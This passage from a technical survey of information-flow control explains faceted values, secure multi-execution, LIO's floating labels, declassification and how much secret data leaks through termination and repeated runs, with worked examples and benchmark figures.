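$$\langle k \;?\; V_H : V_L \rangle$$

where *k* is a principal, meaning a person or website whose data needs protection. Observers who may read *k*'s private data see $V_H$, and everyone else sees $V_L$. A fresh secret has the form $\langle k \,?\, V : \bot\rangle$, where ⊥ means roughly "undefined". A public value needs no facets. Arithmetic applies to each facet separately, so adding 1 to $\langle k \,?\, 42 : 0\rangle$ gives $\langle k \,?\, 43 : 1\rangle$.

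When a conditional tests a faceted value, the program may have to take both branches:

1. It runs the conditional with $V_H$ as the test and adds *k* to the pc. Assignments now change only what *k*'s observers see.
2. It runs the conditional again with $V_L$ as the test and adds $\bar{k}$ ("not *k*") to the pc. Assignments now change only what the other observers see.
3. It combines the two results into one faceted value, restores the old pc and carries on as a single run.

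The pc here is a set of such marks, which records whose version of the run is under way. Suppose that `y` holds the plain value $V_0$ when the program reaches `y := V`, where *V* is also plain. The pc determines what `y` holds next:

| pc | New value of `y` |
|---|---|
| ∅ | $V$ |
| {*k*} | $\langle k \,?\, V : V_0\rangle$ |
| {$\bar{k}$} | $\langle k \,?\, V_0 : V\rangle$ |

If the pc already contains *k*, a further test on *k*'s data uses only the private facet, so nested tests on the same principal's data don't multiply the work.

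Austin and Flanagan trace the copying function under these rules. A branch on ⊥ does nothing, so ⊥ has the same effect here as a default of false:

| Step | `x` = ⟨*k* ? false : ⊥⟩ | `x` = ⟨*k* ? true : ⊥⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| `y := true; z := true` | both true | both true |
| `if x then y := false` | neither version assigns: `y` = true | private version assigns: `y` = ⟨*k* ? false : true⟩ |
| `if y then z := false` | one run for everyone: `z` = false | public version assigns: `z` = ⟨*k* ? true : false⟩ |
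| `return z` | false | ⟨*k* ? true : false⟩ |

A public observer sees false in both columns, and an observer who may read *k*'s data sees `x`. Permissive-upgrade stopped the run in the last column at the test on `y`, but the faceted value still holds the public version of `y`, so the test can go ahead. Austin and Flanagan prove that any run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade or permissive-upgrade also finishes with facets and gives the same result.

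The soundness proof rests on the projection theorem. Replacing every faceted value in a run with the version that a given observer sees yields an ordinary run of the program, without facets. If two faceted runs look the same to that observer at the start, they project to the same ordinary run because ordinary execution is deterministic, so they also look the same at the end. Unlike noninterference, the projection property concerns one run at a time, and it implies noninterference without causing false alarms.

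### The cost of the copies

If three labels form a chain, such as public, confidential and secret, secure multi-execution needs three copies. Independent labels are more expensive because their combinations count as labels too. With medical, financial and criminal records there are eight subsets of {med, fin, crim}, and a program with channels at all eight needs eight copies. (Devriese and Piessens leave out labels that no channel in the program uses.)

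Facets create versions only as the data requires them. Suppose that a clinic computes a score from three secrets:

$$\texttt{ill} = \langle \text{med}\,?\,4:0\rangle,\quad \texttt{debt} = \langle \text{fin}\,?\,2:0\rangle,\quad \texttt{record} = \langle \text{crim}\,?\,1:0\rangle$$

| Line | Times the copies run it | Versions of the result with facets |
|---|---|---|
| `day := day + 1` | 8 | 1 |
| `a := ill + 1` | 8 | 2: ⟨med ? 5 : 1⟩ |
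| `b := ill + debt` | 8 | 4: ⟨med ? ⟨fin ? 6 : 4⟩ : ⟨fin ? 2 : 0⟩⟩ |
| `score := ill + debt + record` | 8 | 8: every number from 0 to 7 |

Someone who may see medical and criminal records but not financial ones sees a score of 5. A later conditional on `score` has to run for eight cases, so facets lose their advantage there. In general, *n* independent principals can produce up to $2^n$ versions.

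Devriese and Piessens measured their method with two labels on a dual-core computer. They used seven benchmarks from Google's V8 suite and one of their own that does a lot of input and output. Running the copies one after the other at least doubled the time on the V8 benchmarks but hardly affected memory, because the low copy had finished before the high copy started. Running them in parallel added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to memory use.

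In Devriese and Piessens's own benchmark, the two parallel copies finished sooner than the original program. The original performs four slow operations in sequence. Each copy performs only the two at its own label, and the copies wait for their operations at the same time. Devriese and Piessens call the benchmark artificial because they added a 10-millisecond pause to every input and output to simulate a slow connection. They also ran it on a dual-core machine, which had one core for each copy.

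Austin and Flanagan compared the two methods on a quad-core laptop. Their program computes eight MD5 hashes, and each principal marks one of the eight inputs as private. The table gives times in seconds:

| Principals | Copies in sequence | Copies in parallel | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 274 | 283 | 311 |
| 1 | 514 | 284 | 349 |
| 2 | 961 | 332 | 387 |
| 3 | 1,784 | 598 | 422 |
| 4 | 3,324 | 1,094 | 462 |
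| 5 | over an hour | 1,982 | 503 |
| 6 | over an hour | over an hour | 541 |
| 8 | over an hour | over an hour | 614 |

The times are so long partly because the test used Narcissus, a JavaScript engine written in JavaScript. Parallel copies are fastest for one or two principals. From three principals on, the copies outnumber the four cores, and each additional principal roughly doubles their running time. With facets, each additional principal adds about 38 seconds. But this benchmark suits facets very well, because each principal's private input goes into a separate hash. A program that combined all eight private inputs, as the clinic's score combines three, could produce 256 versions of one value.

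### Actions in the outside world

The copies of a program can safely repeat a calculation, but they shouldn't each send the same email or ask the user the same question. Outputs aren't repeated because only one copy performs each of them. Actions that both affect the world and return a result are harder to handle. Devriese and Piessens give the example of `window.confirm("Are you sure?")`, which shows a message and returns the user's answer. They treat such actions as inputs. The copy at the input's label asks the question, and higher copies wait for the answer and reuse it. With facets, only the version of the run that matches a file's permissions reads or writes the file.

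The order of events can still change. Suppose a program prints to a secret channel and then to a public one. If the scheduler runs the low copy first, the public output appears first, and someone who can see both channels can tell. This is consistent with the transparency theorem, which covers the sequence of values on each channel separately. A scheduler that finishes the low copy before starting the high copy can also suppress an output. The program `output 1 to secret_out; while true do skip` is secure and normally prints 1, but under that scheduler the low copy loops forever and the high copy never starts.

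An insecure program presents a different problem, because secure multi-execution repairs it without telling anyone. Devriese and Piessens describe a script in a webmail page that puts the text of the user's email into the address of an image and so sends it to another site. Under their method the low copy builds the address from a default value, and the site receives a harmless request. They consider this desirable, and for a script that accidentally sends private data to a statistics service it probably is. (The default has to be a value that the program can handle. They use JavaScript's `undefined`, but the script searches the text for "abc", and calling a search method on `undefined` raises an error in JavaScript.)

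In other cases, the repair could do harm. Suppose the clinic's program sends a reminder through a public channel only when `ill` is true. The low copy uses the default value, false, and sends nothing. The high copy also skips the output, but continues as if the reminder had gone out, and may record in the patient's file that it did. Devriese and Piessens suggest warning the user when the high copy would have sent something to a public channel that differs from what the low copy sent.

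TightLip, an earlier system for Linux, uses a second copy of a program only to detect differences between the two copies' behavior. It gives the second process a version of each confidential file with the secrets removed, then compares the two processes' requests to the operating system. If the requests differ, TightLip can block the request, kill the program or let the second process take over, depending on the policy. But after the first difference the two sequences of requests are no longer comparable, so TightLip has to treat all later output as sensitive.

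Exceptions complicate facets because an error in one version can interrupt the run that the versions share. Austin and Flanagan's Firefox implementation halts if an exception might leak information. *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow with Exceptions* (Austin, Schmitz and Flanagan, 2017) later extended the method to handle exceptions.

### Releasing a secret on purpose

A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, which requires declassification. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy compares the user's guess with a default password, so its answer doesn't show whether the guess was right. The high copy has the right answer but can't write to the public channel. The system would have to pass the answer from the high copy to the low one. Austin and Flanagan point out that this can bring back the timing and termination leaks that separate copies prevent.

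Facets make this easier, because both versions are already in one value. The program only has to move the private answer into the public facet. The danger is that an attacker who can add code to the page may overwrite the answer with the password itself just before the program releases it. Austin and Flanagan guard against this with two labels for each principal: S for data that is secret to the principal, and U for data that the principal doesn't trust. Declassification changes a value as follows:

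$$\langle S\,?\,V_1 : V_2\rangle \;\longmapsto\; \langle U\,?\,\langle S\,?\,V_1 : V_2\rangle : V_1\rangle$$

The outer pair separates the version of the run that includes untrusted data from the version that excludes it. The public sees $V_1$ only in the version without untrusted data. If the attacker's code has replaced the answer with the password, the replacement exists only in the other version, where the secret is not released. The rule also forbids declassification when untrusted data has influenced whether the program reaches it. The projection theorem no longer applies to the trusted public version, because that version now contains released secrets, but the theorem still holds for every other observer.

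### Splitting the run only when necessary

Facets save work by bringing the two versions together after each conditional. This means that if the private version of a branch never finishes, the public version can't continue, so facets guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference. Schmitz, Algehed and colleagues (2018), in *Faceted Secure Multi Execution*, combine facets with separate copies to avoid this. Their example is close to the following program:

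```
1  input x from secret_in;
2  if x > 0 then output x + 1 to secret_out;
3  if x = 42 then (while true do skip);
4  output 0 to public_out
```

Let `x` be ⟨H ? 42 : 0⟩. On line 2, the private version prints 43 and the public version does nothing. Both finish quickly, so the system merges them and continues as a single run. On line 3, the private version hangs. Once it exceeds a time limit, the system splits the rest of the program into two runs, and the public run prints 0. With facets alone, the program would never reach line 4. Secure multi-execution would also have printed 0, but it would have run two copies from the start.

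The security guarantee holds for any finite time limit. A longer limit causes fewer unnecessary splits, and Schmitz and colleagues suggest giving the private version, for example, twice as long as the public version took. After a split, each of the two runs uses facets again. *A Better Facet of Dynamic Information Flow Control* (Ngo, Bielova and colleagues, 2018) had also proposed a version of facets that closes the termination channel. According to Schmitz and colleagues, a slow computation on a secret makes that system restart under secure multi-execution, with a run for every label.

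### Whether transparency has to be expensive

The FlowFox browser and plug-ins for several programming languages implement secure multi-execution, but it is not in general use. In *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), Algehed and Flanagan attribute this partly to the time and memory it uses. Researchers had mostly assumed that better engineering would reduce this overhead, although Algehed, Russo and Flanagan note in *Optimising Faceted Secure Multi-Execution* (2019) that it is rarely studied. Algehed and Flanagan argue that there is a fundamental obstacle to reducing it.

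They model an enforcement mechanism as a procedure *E* that turns any program *p* into a new program *E*[*p*], and the conversion itself must take only polynomial time. The mechanism is secure if *E*[*p*] is secure for every *p*. It is transparent if, for every secure *p* and every input *x*,

$$E[p](x) = p(x)$$

Algehed and Flanagan prove two theorems about mechanisms with both properties:

- Every such mechanism is equivalent to one based on multi-execution, up to a polynomial difference in running time.
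- Every such mechanism that treats the program as a black box, without using its code, takes time exponential in the number of principals.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of people whose data the program uses. Without looking at the code, we can find out what the program prints when it lacks Alice's data only by running it without her data, and the same is true for every combination of people. A web page with scripts and data from 20 independent sites has $2^{20}$ combinations, or more than a million.

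No-sensitive-upgrade, permissive-upgrade and the hybrid monitor avoid this overhead because they aren't transparent. Each runs the program once and sometimes interferes with a secure program. Facets use the program's code, so the theorem about black boxes doesn't apply to them. Under facets, programs that keep different people's secrets apart can still run with little overhead, as the eight hashes did.

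## Labelling each value or the whole computation

Type systems and monitors with a pc attach a label to each variable or value. A monitor can instead keep one label for a whole computation. In the lecture slides *Facets of Information Flow Control*, Vassena calls tracking per variable fine-grained and tracking per computation coarse-grained.

A coarse-grained monitor stores a current label, which usually starts low. When the computation reads data labelled ℓ, the monitor raises the current label to the join of that label and ℓ. Before every write, it checks that the current label may flow to the destination's label. Researchers also call the current label a floating label, because it rises to stay at or above the label of everything the computation has read.

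Operating systems with information-flow control, such as Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, mostly label each process as a whole. Rotenberg's 1974 design did too, but Denning defeated it using a shared variable whose label changed with its contents. The Haskell library LIO prevents that attack by combining a floating label for the computation with fixed labels for stored data.

### The current label in LIO

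Stefan, Russo and colleagues introduced LIO in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (2011) and added exceptions in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012). In Haskell, the type of code shows whether it can perform actions such as writing to a file. LIO defines its own type of action, which checks and updates the current label. Untrusted code can't run ordinary actions inside an LIO action, so LIO works as a library, without changes to the compiler.

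Ordinary variables in LIO have no labels of their own, because the current label protects all of them. Data that needs a different label goes into a labelled value. A program can store a labelled value, copy it or pass it to a function without affecting the current label, which rises only when the program reads the data inside. LIO also has labelled references, which are storage cells with a fixed label and changeable contents.

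A second label, the clearance, limits how high the current label may rise. Write *cur* for the current label, *clr* for the clearance and ℓ for the label of the value or reference involved:

| Operation | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `label ℓ v` | *cur* ⊑ ℓ ⊑ *clr* | seals `v` in a labelled value |
| `unlabel` a value, or read a reference | *cur* ⊔ ℓ ⊑ *clr* | returns the contents and raises *cur* to *cur* ⊔ ℓ |
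| create or write a reference | *cur* ⊑ ℓ ⊑ *clr* | stores the new contents and leaves ℓ unchanged |
| `labelOf` a labelled value | none | returns ℓ without opening the value |

Stefan and colleagues illustrate the clearance with a conference review system. Clarice has a conflict of interest with one paper, so her output channel has a label too low for that paper's reviews. Without a clearance, her code could read a review. LIO would stop it from printing the text, but the code could loop forever if the review began with certain words, and Clarice would learn something about the review when the program hung. With a clearance below the review's label, the code can't open the review.

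### How one read blocks a later write

Here is part of the clinic program in simplified LIO notation. `ill` is a high labelled value, `flag` is a high reference, and `letters` is a low reference. The arrow names an action's result, and `when` is a conditional without an `else` branch.

```
1  i <- unlabel ill
2  when i (writeRef flag 1)
3  n <- readRef letters
4  writeRef letters (n + 1)
```

| Line | Current label after the line | Result |
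|---|---|---|
| start | L | |
| 1 | L ⊔ H = H | opens `ill` |
| 2 | H | may write `flag`, since H ⊑ H |
| 3 | H ⊔ L = H | reads `letters` |
| 4 | H | refuses the write, since H ⋢ L |

The fixed-label monitor accepts the equivalent of this harmless program because its pc returns to low after the conditional. LIO refuses line 4 whether or not the patient is ill. It would do so even without line 2, because opening `ill` raises the current label. A program that keeps reading sensitive data may eventually raise its current label so high that it can't do anything useful, a problem called label creep.

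In return, LIO needs no separate pc. A program must open a secret before branching on it, and opening it raises the current label. The current label therefore already includes the labels of all the conditions that led to the current instruction, along with the labels of any data the program read but never tested.

The copying function from the earlier sections shows the difference. Let `x` be a high labelled value, and let `y` and `z` be low references. The program must open `x` before testing it, so the current label is high from then on. If `x` is true, LIO refuses `y := false`. If `x` is false, the program skips that assignment, but the current label is still high, so LIO refuses `z := false`. A monitor that restores the pc after the first conditional would allow `z := false` in this case. LIO also doesn't have to find where a conditional ends, because the label doesn't change there.

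### Restoring the label with `toLabeled`

To avoid label creep, a programmer can put the work on a secret inside a `toLabeled` block:

```
1  toLabeled H (do
2      i <- unlabel ill
3      when i (writeRef flag 1))
4  n <- readRef letters
5  writeRef letters (n + 1)
```

LIO runs the block as follows:

1. It checks that the stated label, here H, lies between the current label and the clearance.
2. It runs the block, whose operations may raise the current label.
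3. It checks that the final current label is no higher than the stated label.
4. It seals the block's result in a labelled value with the stated label, then restores the old current label.

The current label is high on lines 2 and 3 and low again on line 4, so line 5 succeeds. This is safe because the secret can leave the block only inside the sealed result or in a reference with a sufficiently high label. If the block returned the patient's diagnosis, the program could store the sealed diagnosis and still update `letters`. Opening the diagnosis would raise the current label again.

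The programmer has to state the label in advance because any code can inspect a labelled value's label. Suppose a block reads `ill`, labelled {med}, and then reads `debt`, labelled {fin}, only if the patient is ill. If LIO gave the result the final current label, that label would be {med} for healthy patients and {med, fin} for ill ones. Code outside the block could then learn the diagnosis without opening the result. Stating {med, fin} in advance gives the result the same label in both cases.

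If the programmer states only {med}, the check in step 3 fails when the patient is ill. *Dynamic IFC Theorems for Free!* (2020) explains that it would be unsound for this failure to raise an exception that the surrounding code can catch. LIO can restore the old label only at a point that every path through the block reaches. An exception gives the block a second exit, and if the surrounding code caught it at the old, low label, that code would learn that the patient was ill. Ordinary exceptions that escape from a block cause the same problem. LIO therefore labels each exception with the current label when the program raises it, and `catch` joins that label to the current label before it runs the handler.

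`toLabeled` can also leak through termination. If a block loops forever when the patient is ill, the public code after it never runs. In a program with several threads, another thread might detect this and act on it. The concurrent version of LIO therefore removes `toLabeled`, and programs instead start a separate thread for work on secrets.

### Whether coarse tracking loses precision

A coarse-grained system may not have to reject more harmless programs than a fine-grained one, although researchers long believed that it must because it records less. In the repaired clinic program, `toLabeled` can confine a high label to two lines. If the `toLabeled` blocks are small enough, perhaps a coarse-grained system can track every value separately.

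Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, proved this for static checking. They compare two type systems for a small functional language. The fine-grained one puts a label on every type, including types inside other types, so a low pair can contain a high diagnosis and a low address. In the coarse-grained one, a computation has the type

$$\mathbb{C}\ \ell_1\ \ell_2\ \tau$$

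where τ is the type of its result, $\ell_1$ is a lower bound on the labels of everything it writes, and $\ell_2$ is an upper bound on the labels of everything it has examined. If one computation follows another, the first one's $\ell_2$ must be no higher than the second one's $\ell_1$. This prevents the second from writing what the first has learned to a lower place. `toLabeled` turns a computation of the type above into one of type $\mathbb{C}\ \ell_1\ \bot\ (\textsf{Labeled}\ \ell_2\ \tau)$, where ⊥ is the lowest label. The label moves from the computation to its result.

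To translate a fine-grained program into a coarse-grained one, Rajani and Garg turn each expression into a computation whose second label is ⊥. Whenever the program has to open a value, for instance to test it or take a pair apart, the translation uses `toLabeled` to bring the label back down. In LIO's notation, `score := ill + debt` would become something like this:

```
score <- toLabeled {med, fin} (do
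    a <- unlabel ill
    b <- unlabel debt
    return (a + b))
```

The score has the label {med, fin}, as it would in a fine-grained system, and the current label is back to its old value when the next line of the program starts.

The translation in the other direction is less surprising. It turns each computation into a function that runs only when called. Its type records the lower bound on the function's writes, and the function's result carries the label $\ell_2$.

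Both translations preserve well-typedness and behavior, but a translation could do that even if it replaced every label with ⊥ and so discarded the policy. Rajani and Garg therefore also derive noninterference for each system from the other's noninterference theorem, which would be impossible if the translation lost the meaning of the labels. Their `toLabeled` is more permissive than the one in HLIO, the system they adapted, where the label can't always fall all the way to ⊥.

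Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding result for monitors in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, which extends a 2019 conference paper. Their programs can inspect labels while they run, so a translation has to preserve the results of those inspections as well as the ordinary results. The translation from fine to coarse again requires something like `toLabeled`.

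Translating coarse-grained programs into fine-grained ones requires a new operation, `taint`, which makes the fine-grained monitor less precise. Suppose a coarse-grained program opens `ill` and then reads the current label, which is H. A fine-grained monitor would label the contents of `ill` H but leave the pc low, so the translated program would read L instead. It could also make public writes that the original program could not. The translation therefore inserts `taint` to raise the pc wherever the coarse-grained program would have raised its current label.

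Vassena and colleagues used the program Agda to check their proofs. The security proofs for the fine-grained languages were 43% to 74% longer than those for the coarse-grained ones, which supports the common view that coarse-grained systems are easier to get right.

These theorems prove only that a suitable program exists in each system, and it may not be one a programmer would want to write. Coarse-grained systems usually need fewer annotations, sometimes only one for an entire thread, and Rajani and Garg take this as a reason to prefer them. But a single annotation for a thread gives only thread-level precision. To match a fine-grained system, the translation inserts a `toLabeled` block almost everywhere the program opens a value. Vassena and colleagues call this translation a naive algorithm for dividing a program into compartments, and a programmer would presumably choose fewer, larger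 compartments.

The theorems don't cover running time either. A coarse-grained monitor has fewer labels to update, but a program translated to run under it has to create and open a labelled value at nearly every step, which could easily cancel that advantage.

### References whose labels change

LIO's references have fixed labels, which is inconvenient for something like a log. If the log is labelled low, the program can't record an error after reading a secret. If it is labelled high, the program can't send the log to a user even when it contains nothing secret.

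Buiras and colleagues show what happens if writing to a reference simply raises its label to the current label. Let `tmp` be a low reference and `secret` a high one:

```
toLabeled H (do
    h <- readRef secret
    when h (writeRef tmp 0))
return (labelOf tmp == H)
```

The write raises the label of `tmp` to H if the secret is true and leaves it at L otherwise. The last line runs at a low current label and returns the secret. This is essentially Denning's attack on Rotenberg's design. The `toLabeled` block corresponds to her first process, whose high label disappeared when it ended.

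The label of `tmp` is itself information, so Buiras and colleagues give it a label too. This label on the label is the current label at the moment when the program creates the reference, and it never changes. A program may upgrade the reference only if

$$cur \sqsubseteq \text{label on the label}$$

In the example, the label of `tmp` is itself labelled L, and the current label inside the block is H, so the program can't change the label of `tmp` there. It has to upgrade `tmp` before reading the secret. This restriction is essentially the no-sensitive-upgrade rule.

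Buiras and colleagues also show that the original LIO can already express such references. An outer reference holds an inner reference that contains the data, and both have fixed labels. To upgrade the data, the program copies it into a new inner reference with a higher label and stores that reference in the outer one. Because this construction only combines LIO's existing references, its security follows from the existing proof for LIO. Hunt and Sands's translation for static checking similarly replaced a variable whose label changes with several whose labels are fixed.

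Programmers may not know which references they will need to upgrade. LIO can upgrade every reference automatically just before it raises the current label. In the copying function, opening `x` then makes both `y` and `z` high, whatever the value of `x`. A hybrid monitor gets the same result by analysing the skipped branch. LIO's automatic upgrading needs no analysis, but it also raises the labels of references that neither branch could write to.

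These upgrades outlast a `toLabeled` block, so untrusted code inside a block could read highly secret data and so raise the label of every reference in the program. To prevent this, Buiras and colleagues add an operation, `withRefs`, that lists the references a piece of code may use. Automatic upgrades inside that code then affect only the listed references and any nested inside them.

In an extended version of their paper (2015), Buiras and colleagues compare automatic upgrading with permissive-upgrade, which marks a variable as partially leaked and stops the run if the program branches on it. They find that neither is always more permissive. Versions of their two examples appear below. `h` is high and true, and `x` and `y` start low:

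| Program | Permissive-upgrade | LIO with automatic upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| `x := false; if h then x := true; if x then skip` | stops at `if x`, because `x` is partially leaked | finishes, because reading `h` made `x` high |
| `x := true; if h then y := true; if x then output 1` | prints 1, because `x` is still low | refuses the output, because reading `h` made `x` high too |

In both programs, LIO treats each conditional as a `toLabeled` block, so the current label falls again after each one. Putting the first conditional of the second program in a `withRefs` that lists only `y` keeps `x` low, and LIO prints 1. Permissive-upgrade could also finish the first program if it had the annotation `<H>x`, so the comparison applies only to programs without annotations.

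## How much information still leaks past a sound mechanism

No-sensitive-upgrade stops the copying function from the earlier sections when the secret `x` is true and lets it return a result when `x` is false, so an observer can tell the two cases apart. The monitor's soundness theorem permits this leak but limits it. If the public inputs stay fixed, every run that finishes has the same public result, so the observer sees either that result or a halt and learns at most one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, object that researchers often cited this limit for programs that can print while they run, where it doesn't hold.

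### One result or a series of outputs

For a program that produces a single result, termination-insensitive noninterference is the definition from the first section: two runs that agree on their public inputs and both finish must give the same public result. A program that prints a secret and then hangs would pass, so Askarov and colleagues define the property by what an observer can work out from the outputs so far. Fix the public inputs, and let $K(o)$ be the set of secrets for which the program's public output begins with the sequence *o*. The smaller the set, the more the observer knows. The program satisfies the property if, for every sequence *o* and next value *v* that it can print,

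$$K(o \cdot v) \;=\; \bigcup_{v'} K(o \cdot v').$$

The left side is what the observer knows after seeing the value *v*. The right side is what the observer would know after learning only that the program had printed another value. The observer may therefore learn something from seeing that another value was printed, but nothing more from the value itself.

For deterministic programs, this amounts to the condition in Sabelfeld and Russo's theorem. If two runs have the same public inputs, the output of one must be a prefix of the output of the other. If the observer can tell when a program finishes normally, finishing counts as a last output. In that case, `if secret then output 1` produces "1, done" when `secret` is true and "done" when it is false. Neither is a prefix of the other, so the program violates the condition.

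*Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) recommends the name "progress-insensitive" for the version of termination-insensitive noninterference that covers programs with a series of outputs, because the observer learns from how far the program gets.

### Counting up to the secret

This program, adapted from Askarov and colleagues, satisfies the definition and can leak the whole secret:

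```
i := 0;
while i <= max do
    output i;
    if i = secret then (while true do skip);
    i := i + 1
```

It prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs after printing the secret. Let `secret` be a number from 0 to 7:

| What the observer sees | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 7 |
| 0, 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 to 7 |
| 0, 1, 2, then nothing more | 2 |

The type system accepts the program because the outer loop has a low test, so its body may print, and the branch on the secret contains no output or assignment. No-sensitive-upgrade and the hybrid monitor let it run for the same reason. The program `for i = 0 to secret (output i); while true do skip` behaves identically, but the type system rejects it because it prints inside a loop whose test depends on the secret.

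Askarov and colleagues wrote versions of the counting program that passed the checkers of Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK, three languages or tools with static flow checks. In FlowCaml, they also made the program reveal the secret by crashing instead of hanging, with a stack overflow when the count reached the secret.

They then prove that no program satisfying the definition can leak much more than this one. After any sequence of outputs, the program can only print the one value that the definition allows or print nothing more. An observer who waits for up to *t* outputs can therefore see at most *t* + 1 different results, one for each point at which the program might hang and one for no hang. By contrast, a program that could print either 0 or 1 at each step, depending on the secret, could produce $2^t$ different sequences.

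To identify every *N*-bit secret with certainty, the observer needs a separate situation for each of the $2^N$ possible values, so *t* must be at least $2^N - 1$. A program that satisfies the definition therefore cannot reliably leak its secret in time polynomial in *N*.

An observer might be content with a good guess. If all secrets are equally likely, each situation supports one best guess, and each guess is right for one secret in $2^N$. Hence

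$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \;\le\; \frac{t+1}{2^N}.$$

A blind guess succeeds with probability $1/2^N$, so watching the run adds at most $t/2^N$ to the chance of success. If $t$ is polynomial in $N$, this advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $N$.

At a million outputs a second, the bound gives these figures:

| Secret | Possible values | Time to count through them | Best chance of a correct guess after an hour |
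|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 84% |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 1 in 10²⁹ |

A real attack can go faster. Askarov and colleagues replaced the printing with writes to shared memory, which a second process checked at intervals. If the value hadn't changed since the last check, the second process treated the program as hung. On a 3 GHz processor, they recovered a 32-bit secret in under 6 seconds. At that rate, recovering a credit card number with 15 significant digits (about 50 bits) would take roughly 18½ days, and recovering a 128-bit key would still be infeasible.

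The bound on guessing depends on all secrets being equally likely, which is true of a random key but not of a password or a diagnosis. When some values are more likely than others, a program can print those first. If a password is among the ten million most common, a program that prints that list at a million values a second reveals it within ten seconds, however long the password is. The result about certainty doesn't depend on how likely each secret is, but it guarantees only that the observer will fail to learn some secrets, and those may be ones that nobody uses.

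### Running the program again

Both results also assume a single run. Suppose a public input selects which 32-bit quarter of a 128-bit key the counting program counts up to. Four runs, at a million outputs a second, then reveal the whole key in under five hours.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, show that repeated runs are dangerous even for programs that print nothing along the way. They compare three loops, where `h` is secret and the attacker chooses `l`:

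| Program | What repeated runs reveal about a *k*-bit secret |
|---|---|
| `while h ≠ 0 do skip` | one bit, the same one every time |
| `while h = l do skip` | everything, after up to $2^k$ runs |
| `while (h & l) ≠ 0 do skip` | everything, after *k* runs |

In the last program, `&` compares two numbers bit by bit. The attacker sets `l` to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and each run hangs if the corresponding bit of `h` is 1. With a Jif program of this kind, Birgisson and Sabelfeld leaked about one bit a second on an ordinary desktop computer, fast enough to obtain a credit card number within a minute.

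A monitor that stops runs has the same weakness. No-sensitive-upgrade stops `if (h & l) ≠ 0 then public := 1` exactly when the bit of `h` selected by `l` is 1. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that an untracked retry loop around a monitor can repeat a one-bit leak until it has leaked the entire secret.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy is a type system that labels data for integrity as well as secrecy. It forbids data that is both secret and under the attacker's influence from affecting whether a program halts. The loop `while h ≠ 0 do skip` is still allowed, since the attacker can't change which fact about `h` its termination reveals. The type system is meant to limit the leak to one bit over any number of runs, beyond what the policy deliberately releases. This suits a service such as a medical database, where an analyst may send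 unlimited queries but doesn't write the code that answers them.

### Guarantees that cover progress

A stronger definition counts hanging as something that must not depend on the secret. In the notation above, progress-sensitive noninterference requires

$$K(o \cdot v) = K(o),$$

so that an output teaches the observer nothing, not even by appearing. The counting program fails this test at its second output, which rules out 0. A program that passes is also safe to run repeatedly, since no run reveals anything.

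This property is hard to enforce because a checker has to know whether loops halt. Type systems for it have usually forbidden any loop whose condition depends on a secret. *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security* (Moore, Askarov and Chong, 2012) begins with a more flexible type system, which gives each command a termination level that limits what an observer can learn from the command finishing. A loop's termination level includes the label of its condition, the pc and the termination level of its body. In a sequence `c; c'`, the type system joins the termination level of `c` to the pc for `c'`.

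A loop on a secret therefore raises the pc for everything after it, and the program may no longer print publicly. Moore and colleagues give this example, where `secret` is high and `stride` is low:

```
while secret > 0 do secret := secret - stride;
output 1
```

If `stride` is positive, the loop always ends and the output reveals nothing. If it is zero or negative, the output appears only if `secret` started at zero or less. The type system can't determine the value of `stride` in advance, so it rejects the program.

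The programmer can recover such programs by wrapping the loop in an annotation called a cast. The type system then lets the program print after the loop, but a termination oracle checks the loop during the run. The oracle is a procedure that tries to prove, from public information alone, that the loop will halt or that it will hang. If it can't prove either, the run stops. Unlike a stop under no-sensitive-upgrade, this one reveals no secrets, because the oracle's answer depends only on public data. Moore and colleagues built an oracle that searches for a quantity guaranteed to fall on every pass of the loop. No oracle can succeed on every loop, so some harmless runs will still stop.

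They also modified the Jif compiler to flag loops that might leak in this way and ran it on one large Jif program. They inspected every flagged loop and concluded that all of them would halt, for reasons that were easy to see. This suggests that careful programmers seldom write loops that need the exemption, though one program is weak evidence.

Moore and colleagues add a budget for programs that must leak a little. Each loop whose termination may depend on a secret uses up part of the budget, and the program ends when it runs out. Even without such leaks, the guarantee does not cover timing. When `stride` is 1, the program above always prints 1, but a large secret makes it print later.

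Most systems enforce only the weaker, progress-insensitive guarantee. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* explains that enforcing the stronger, progress-sensitive guarantee usually means rejecting every loop on protected data, and that leaks through progress alone are slow. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) argues that the weaker guarantee is too permissive against an active attacker, who can cause a hang on purpose. In its example, an application uses the user's location, and a request may hang because a server doesn't respond or because someone wrote the code to hang at certain locations. A progress-sensitive check would forbid the application from revealing even that the signal is poor, while a progress-insensitive one would allow the deliberate leak. The paper proposes a condition between the two.

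Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, address the problem in systems that mix trusted and untrusted code. They treat a permitted leak through progress as a form of declassification, so a policy can allow it in trusted code and forbid it elsewhere. A mostly standard monitor can enforce such a policy.

### Leaving implicit flows untracked

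All these leaks are slow in a single run because the program must hang to give anything away, and it can hang only once. (Concurrent programs are faster, since each process can hang separately.) Without tracking of implicit flows, a program needs no such trick:

```
i := 0;
while i < k do
    if secret mod 2 = 1 then output 1 else output 0;
    secret := secret div 2;
    i := i + 1
```

This loop repeats the first section's test on the last bit, so it copies a *k*-bit secret in *k* passes. At a million passes a second, copying a 128-bit key takes 128 microseconds. Each extra bit adds one pass to this loop but doubles the work of the counting program.

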